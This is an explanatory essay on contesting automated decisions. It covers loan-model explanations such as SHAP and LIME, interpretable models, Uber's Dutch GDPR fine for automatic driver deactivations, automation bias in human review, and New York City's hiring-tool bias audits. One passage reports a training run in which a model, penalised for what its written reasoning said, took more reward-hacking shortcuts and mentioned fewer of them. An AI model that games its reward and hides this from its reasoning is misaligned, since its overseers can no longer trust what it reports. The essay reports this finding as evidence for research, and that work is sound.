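Training involves many arbitrary choices, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trained 100 such models and 40 of them would have approved the applicant. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This minimum can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show on its own that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It seems better suited to identifying cases that a person should review.

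Incorrect data are much stronger evidence. If the applicant proves that she never missed the payment, and the model approves her once the record is corrected, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the data the lender used. She also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which would let her submit corrected values and get a new result.

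She could also bring evidence that the model didn't use, such as ten years of rent paid on time. The paper proves that, if models make the best possible use of their data, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the lender's formula has no term for rent, so an employee would have to judge how much it matters. She and the lender would probably negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues think people in the EU may already have a right to such evidence, because the GDPR's right to contest a decision would be meaningless without it. The ruling in CK's case did not go that far. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would be expensive and could expose companies' secrets. They suggest that a company that cannot support challenges perhaps should not automate the decision.

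Huang and Grote judge explanations somewhat more favourably, partly because they require less of them. They define information as supporting contestability if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. An explanation that the applicant would have got the loan by asking for slightly more money would probably meet this definition, although it would not settle what the outcome of the review should be.

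Their strongest case is discrimination. If a model would have offered someone an interview had they been white and otherwise the same, that counterfactual may be enough to challenge the decision. The person does not need to show that they would have done the job well, because the company should not have used their race at all. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical grounds, so their argument that explanations are weak does not cover such cases.

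Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A company can choose the one that suits it, which is known as "explanation hacking". It might also take many attempts to find the one that matters. A model could reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of their own race. Somebody therefore has to test combinations of protected characteristics, which grow exponentially as more characteristics are included. Discrimination can also work through a proxy such as a postcode, in which case changing only the applicant's race would not reveal it.

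Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of questions of their own choosing, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. They limit the number because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. The case worker may be the most expensive part of the proposal, but also the most important, because applicants might not know what to ask.

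Both papers therefore recommend that applicants be able to question the model, and neither relies on an explanation to expose a wrong record. Freiesleben and colleagues seem right that an explanation rarely proves a factual mistake, but it can still help people see where to look. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Once he learns that his diet decided the prediction, he knows which medical record to produce.

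### When the methods disagree

An applicant who received explanations from several methods could find that they conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

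Some differences between methods are harmless. LIME gave the applicant's missed payment a weight of −0.8 and the Shapley calculation gave it −0.6, but LIME's number is the effect of one more missed payment on her score, while the Shapley number is how much the missed payment contributed to the gap between her score and the average. Nearly all the data scientists said they would not compare such numbers directly. They worried when methods disagreed about which factors mattered most, or whether a factor helped or hurt.

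More recent tests on credit data suggest that SHAP and LIME often identify similar factors but are less reliable about their order, which matters if a notice has room for only two or three reasons. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall, but on only one of the top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. On the German Credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that two versions of SHAP and LIME broadly agreed on whether credit history, loan size and loan length raised or lowered the predicted risk.

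Counterfactuals also vary with the search method used to find them. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) applied three search methods to one refused German applicant, and each found a different set of changes that would have led to approval. The applicant's current account contributed most to the improvement in two of the sets, and another factor contributed most in the third.

Shanklin and colleagues show that measures of how faithful an explanation is to the model also conflict, so they cannot settle these disputes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either a missed payment or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes a test of sufficiency, because that fact alone is enough for a refusal, but it fails a test of comprehensiveness, because she would still be refused without the missed payment. Both tests measure something real, and which one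 a lender should use depends on what the explanation is for. A regulator that demands "accurate" reasons without saying more therefore leaves the choice of test to the lender.

Even a faithful explanation can leave out something important. In Pratama and Tseng's data, each loan has a grade that already reflects the borrower's credit history. Their combined model relied heavily on the grade, so previous defaults came sixteenth out of seventeen factors in the SHAP ranking. A refusal notice based on that ranking would not mention previous defaults, although they had influenced the decision through the grade. A provider can also make explanations of this kind show harmless factors when the model actually relies on objectionable ones.

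### Why Shapley shares can mislead

With the lender's formula, the applicant would be right to take her negative share for income to mean that earning more would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences are unreliable for more flexible models, including ordinary neural networks.

Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference score, as hers added up to −1.25. It is linear if, in a model where the factors do not interact, each factor gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

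A model with a single factor shows where the problem comes from. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and is −0.5 at €30,000 and 0.75 at €35,000. Measured against someone earning €35,000, an applicant earning €30,000 gets a share of −1.25 for income, however the score changes between those two incomes. Her explanation would therefore be the same whether a small pay rise would help or hurt her. It would help if the score climbs steadily, and hurt if the score dips just above €30,000 before rising sharply.

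Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any share and any pattern of behaviour near the applicant, as long as the model can vary freely elsewhere. Someone who uses only the shares therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a coin toss at judging whether raising a factor would raise the score, or whether the model is sensitive to that factor at all.

This result covers the worst case, so Shapley shares could still be informative about many real models. The researchers tested this by training neural networks on standard datasets and using each explanation method to predict whether a moderate increase in one factor would raise or lower the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained did better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

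This problem does not affect linear models such as the loan formula, because their weights are the same everywhere and a comparison with a distant reference does no harm. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The applicant who wonders about a pay rise could have the lender rerun her application with an income of €31,000, then €32,000 and so on. Freiesleben and colleagues want this kind of what-if access for other reasons. It would give her an answer about the model itself, though she would still have to supply the correct number of missed payments.

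### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her argument that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often misrepresent the model, and give no formal guarantee of accountability.

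The three-term loan formula is the kind of model Rudin favours. If the lender gave the applicant the formula and her data, she could remove the false missed payment, redo the sum and show that she should have been approved. She would not need LIME or SHAP, so there would be no approximation to dispute. The Court of Justice's objection to complex formulas might well not apply to a formula this short if the lender explained each term in a sentence.

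A common objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. In Pratama and Tseng's study, the difference was large. They tested models on 6,517 applications, 5,095 of them from people who repaid. Logistic regression, a standard method built on a weighted sum like the loan formula, wrongly declined 570 of those people and missed 473 defaults. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, wrongly declined 44 and missed 370. The study's far more elaborate combination of models wrongly declined only four fewer people than the random forest and missed only six fewer defaults. A lender could therefore replace the most complicated model with a random forest and lose little accuracy, but logistic regression would have wrongly declined hundreds more applicants.

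The study tested no other interpretable model, and better ones exist. An additive model, for example, gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results, so the effect of income can level off at high incomes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on data arranged in tables, especially on small datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds a limited loss of accuracy in some and none in others.

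The performance lost by using an interpretable model varies a lot with the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset the best opaque model scored 0.82 and a decision tree scored 0.79, while on another they scored 0.64 and 0.45. The paper's own interpretable neural network nearly matched the opaque model on the second of these, and its largest shortfall on any dataset was 0.88 against 0.94. These are the developers' results for their own method, but they suggest that a lender should try several interpretable models before deciding it needs an opaque one.

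Interpretable models have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets, found that models designed to use as few terms as possible took significantly longer to train. Some models are also interpretable only in theory. Koike (2026) writes in *BAM* that additive models that include pairs of interacting factors often learn curves too irregular for practitioners to make sense of. Koike restricted each pair to one simple shape and nearly matched the accuracy of the irregular versions on six datasets.

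Rudin's position looks strong for decisions based on a table of facts about each person. A lender that wants to use an opaque model should at least be able to say how many more mistakes the best interpretable model would make. The argument does not extend to systems that have to read documents or answer customers because, as Leonelli writes, "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree".

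Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract the facts from a person's documents and a Bayesian network to reach a conclusion from them. The network is a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts have drawn up in advance. People could then challenge a particular step in the reasoning. The design is still a proposal, and Leonelli says that nobody has found a reliable way to translate between ordinary language and the network's variables. A language model, like a clerk, could misread a bank statement and record a missed payment that never happened.

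### Language models that state their own reasons

Language models appeal to lenders because they can write explanations in plain English. For example, they can turn another model's Shapley shares into a paragraph for the customer. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small language model and closely examined the case of an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The main reason for the high predicted risk was the size of the loan. The generated explanation left this out and instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and loan purpose, although all three had lowered the predicted risk according to the Shapley shares.

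A single case with a small model doesn't show how often this happens, and current models would probably do better. The researchers also describe a simple safeguard in which software checks that the text names the largest factor, mentions only factors from the list and gets their directions right. If the text fails any of these checks, the software can send a standard letter instead.

That check is possible because there are figures to compare the text with. There may be none when a language model makes the decision itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a lender used one to assess applications, the written reasoning might leave out some of what affected the decision, even if it seemed to be the explanation the applicant wants.

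Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, provides evidence on this from a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model was learning to take shortcuts that earned a high score without doing the task properly. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of the shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

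The comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts out of its written reasoning. The percentages come from one small run and may not carry over to other models or tasks. Even before the training, the model left out about one shortcut in nine, so its written reasoning was already incomplete.

A lender could cause the same problem with good intentions. If it penalised a language model for mentioning applicants' neighbourhoods, the model might learn to leave them out of its written reasoning but still take them into account. The refused applicant would then receive a fluent, unobjectionable explanation that omitted the real reason. Methods that read a model's activations try to detect such influences without relying on what the model writes. Someone without access to the model's internals could still change only the neighbourhood on the application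 and see whether the decision changes.

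## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its software had blocked drivers from working without anyone checking first. The authority had to establish whether a person took part in the decision to block drivers and what Uber had told them, but it did not need to explain why the software had picked out a particular driver.

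The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered, among other things, the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU and its automated deactivations. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, dates the complaint to 2019 in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026).

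Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers.

The third decision concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud, which are taking a detour to inflate the fare and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and to a permanent one if they persisted.

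### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Dutch authority found that Uber's automatic deactivations met both conditions. The CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations, and a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything through Uber.

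Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, describes Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. A driver therefore does not have to object before it applies. A company may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
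- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

If a person properly considers the case before the company decides, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. Otherwise, the company needs one of the exceptions, and a person must be available afterwards to reconsider the decision. Offering drivers an appeal therefore does not on its own make an automatic suspension lawful.

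Uber might have argued that it needed automatic suspensions to perform its contracts, since a driver who is cheating passengers can continue until somebody reviews the case. But it is hard to call automation necessary when a company could employ people to check. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that would remove this difficulty by letting a company rely on automated decisions alone even where a human could make them, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

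The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, a breach of Article 13 according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects their data, whether or not they ask, whereas CK used her right to an explanation by asking Dun & Bradstreet for one. A driver who does not know that software can deactivate him has little reason to demand that a person review his case.

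### The size of the fine and Uber's appeal

The GDPR caps fines for such breaches at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was 46% of the maximum, or 1.85% of turnover. PPC Land notes that the published summary does not divide the amount between the two breaches, so it is hard to tell how much of it was for the missing human review.

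Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, but the authority found that it did so for drivers with persistently low ratings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that the policies were "discontinued years ago" and that drivers can now appeal. The authority agrees that the breaches have stopped.

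Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. It does not show how many drivers lost a day's or a week's income to a fraud alert, and the authority has not published a total either.

The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had appealed and that there was no final court decision. Uber is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. Large GDPR fines often face setbacks on appeal. For example, a Luxembourg court has sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator. The dispute over permanent deactivations is mostly about facts, so the outcome may depend on Uber's own records of who did what before an account closed. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

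### When a reviewer does not count

The Dutch authority found no human involvement in the deactivations it penalised. Cases are harder to judge when a company employs reviewers who might simply approve whatever the software proposes. Dutch courts had already considered this problem in lawsuits that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company.

The first rulings came in 2021. In March the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola had made automated decisions about its drivers within the meaning of Article 22. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier court finding of this kind about workers (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The same court also ordered Uber to reinstate a group of drivers whose dismissals it held to be solely automated (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not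 appeared in court to defend that case, so the judgment reveals little about what Uber's reviewers did.

Uber did defend another case, brought by four drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure Uber relied on. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. The first court accepted that people had been involved.

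On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The court considered the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human intervention plausible.

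The court could reach this conclusion without deciding whether the reviewers were careless. Uber had a written procedure requiring them to think for themselves but did not show that they had followed it in these three cases. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs records of individual decisions.

An interview is fairly weak proof, though, because a reviewer could listen to a driver and then confirm the software's finding as a matter of routine. BDK Advokati take the ruling to mean that the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority said much the same in draft guidance in March 2025, adding that reviewers must actually overrule the software when this is warranted. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling also supports this reading, since it treated a credit score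 as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

The Court of Appeal also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrecy justified refusing the drivers any information about the automated decisions. But the drivers did not immediately get what they wanted after winning. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with a court order in the case of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

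### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers with full authority to overrule software can still fail to do so. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

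| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. These were specialists who could see the whole image. An employee who sees mainly the data that triggered a fraud alert would probably find it harder to notice a mistake. The percentages will not apply directly, though, because reading scans differs too much from judging fraud.

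*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from real decisions at a child welfare hotline in the United States, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

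The hotline study is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the mammography experiment because the researchers did not assign the errors at random, but it took place at work, with real consequences. The hotline staff also had the caller's account and other records to compare with the score. For a suspended driver, the closest equivalent is his own explanation. He may know that the road was closed or that the passenger asked him to stop somewhere, which a reviewer who sees only the route and the fare cannot know. The interview that persuaded the Court of Appeal can therefore give a reviewer missing information as well as serve as legal proof.

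In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. Green also argues that requiring this oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green would have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

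The second of those demands seems reasonable for companies too, and the hotline study suggests that some of them could meet it. It would also be useful in places outside Europe that require human review, such as Colorado. The usual statistic, how often reviewers overrule the software, is not enough, because a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are not really checking. If software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 50 of them are innocent, a reviewer who confirms every flag is right 95% of the time but has helped none of the innocent ones.

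A company could tell the difference by mixing cases with a known answer into the reviewers' queue, as the mammography researchers did. If the reviewers cleared only four of 20 deliberately false flags, they would probably miss most genuine mistakes as well. The company would have to make sure that no real driver lost work because of the test.

### What the regulator could prove from outside the software

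The finding against Uber did not depend on understanding a model. If software closes an account and no employee opens the file until the next day, the first decision was automated, whether the software used a neural network or a single rule about average ratings. Logs, staff instructions and the messages sent to drivers are enough to establish this. Access to these records is outside-the-box access, though a regulator can demand them far more easily than a driver can.

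Some of this information could be public. In *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, Privacy International (2026), a campaigning organisation, asks companies to keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers. The register would include how much authority reviewers have and what training they received. This would help drivers know what to ask for, but it would not have settled the case of the four drivers, because Uber already had a procedure that looked adequate on paper.

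The same records cannot show whether the drivers had cheated, or whether the fraud rules or customer ratings counted against drivers of a particular ethnic origin more than against others. Even an attentive reviewer who handles one file at a time would probably not notice such a pattern.

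## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Checking whether software treats one group worse than another requires comparing many decisions. In 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require such comparisons for commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

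### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. That output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the DCWP's rules means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
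- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people

An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is therefore not covered by the law. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. The Workday feature that brings up past applicants for recruiters may well fall under that exemption.

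The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may have its own product audited, but if nobody audits it, only the employer breaks the law.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website, including the source of the data and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, such as one for a disability, but the law does not require the employer to offer a different process.

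The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is small compared with what a discrimination lawsuit can cost a large employer.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 applicants in one group and 45 of 150 in another. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the first group's impact ratio is

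0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

The auditor calculates this for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require figures for age or disability, although the applicants in *Mobley* allege discrimination on both grounds.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The DCWP confirms that the law requires no "specific actions based on the results of a bias audit", so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and American employers usually judge their figures by a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example, four-fifths of 30% is 24%, or 48 of the 200 applicants, so the tool selected eight too few to meet the guideline.

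The federal agency that handles job discrimination calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. When a group is small, one person can change whether a tool meets the guideline. The city's rules include a sample audit in which a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men. The women's impact ratio is 0.79, just under the guideline's threshold, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. To limit this problem, the rules let auditors omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, and explain the omission.

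The calculation is different when a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor finds the median score, works out what share of each group scored above it, and compares those shares. Employers may use a different cutoff, however. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the ratio of their shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them come from one group and five from the other, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.33.

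### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues tested the law a few months after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers for corrections. The final count was 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

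Outsiders cannot tell from these numbers how many employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might use one but give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Two employers could use the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

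The audits the researchers found were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have an obvious reason to do this, since a poor ratio on their website could become evidence in a discrimination case. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than audits overall.

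Gerchick and colleagues, a team from universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this result and the earlier, far more favourable one comes from the way of counting. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, many of them for small groups, so a single low ratio can easily occur by chance. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women.

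### The state's check on enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. It covered the two years from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined complaint records, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated a check that the DCWP had done on 32 companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an account by a law firm, gives the main results:

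| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Test calls to 311 about hiring tools | 75% never reached the DCWP |
| The DCWP's check of 32 companies | One case of non-compliance |
| The Comptroller's check of the same companies | At least 17 potential cases |

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits. The Comptroller found potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results.

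All 32 companies had published an audit, so the Comptroller's figures don't cover employers that published none. Those employers are the harder problem, and complaints are unlikely to expose them because an applicant who never received a notice has no reason to think that software was involved.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools, but it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The changes should therefore do more to improve published audits than to increase the number of employers publishing them.

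### Changes in 2026

New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. It does not change what employers must do, and the city has not rewritten its bias audit law.

Other states have chosen different rules. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since 1 January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. The law also prohibits them from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Illinois does not require a yearly audit, whereas New York City does but attaches no consequence to the result. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not audits. Its courts may consider an employer's own bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers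 some reason to test.

The federal guideline may also matter less than it did. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against unequal effects contradicts Title VII, the main American law on job discrimination. The change to Regulation B moved lending rules in a similar direction. If federal agencies stop acting on low ratios, employers will risk less by publishing one, but they will also have less reason to fix the tool.

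### What a good ratio can hide

A hiring tool may be biased even if its published audit shows every ratio above 0.8, partly because the data on applicants' race and sex is incomplete. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the DCWP does not let auditors infer it. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered those included.

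The researchers calculated how much the missing people could change the ratios. In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 200 applicants in the first group. If another 100 applicants did not state their group, and all of them belonged to the first group and were rejected, that group's selection rate would be 40 out of 300, or 13.3%, and its ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. If the tool selected all 100 instead, the rate would be 140 out of 300 and the ratio 1.56. By this method, the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of missing people.

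Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. Under the more realistic assumption that they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves considerable doubt about audits that appear to clear a tool.

Another problem is that an audit's data may come mostly from other companies. An employer can rely on an audit that pools results from many of a vendor's customers, as long as the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. The customers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose a large employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, while a small one selects 30 of 100 in one group and 15 of 100 in the other. The small employer's ratio of selection rates is 0.5. With the data pooled, the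 rates are 48.2% and 46.8%, and both employers can publish a ratio of 0.97.

Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of which used tools from the interview software company HireVue. Pooling data from several employers might explain this, but the researchers could not confirm it. Readers often had no way to tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it.

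When there is too little real data, the rules let auditors use test data, but they set no standards for it. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. One auditor used a random number generator to score invented applicants, and another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit could show much about how the tool treats real people.

A more basic limit of the impact ratio is that it doesn't measure whether a tool picks good workers. A tool that picked 30% of each group by lottery would have a perfect ratio of 1 but be useless for hiring. An employer would have to compare the tool's scores with how people later performed in the job, which Local Law 144 does not require. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, since a Spanish test for a job that requires Spanish could produce one.

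An auditor can do all of these calculations without inspecting the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, among others, defends testing outcomes alone. Such testing can reveal a disparity that no explanation of a single rejection would show, but the auditor needs complete results from the employer actually using the tool.

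### Suing the vendors

Local Law 144 places no duties on the companies that build hiring software. Two lawsuits try to hold those companies responsible under older laws.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. His central claim is that Workday became employers' agent when they handed it part of their hiring decisions, and so is itself liable for discrimination. If the courts agree, a vendor could no longer avoid liability by pointing out that its customers do the hiring.

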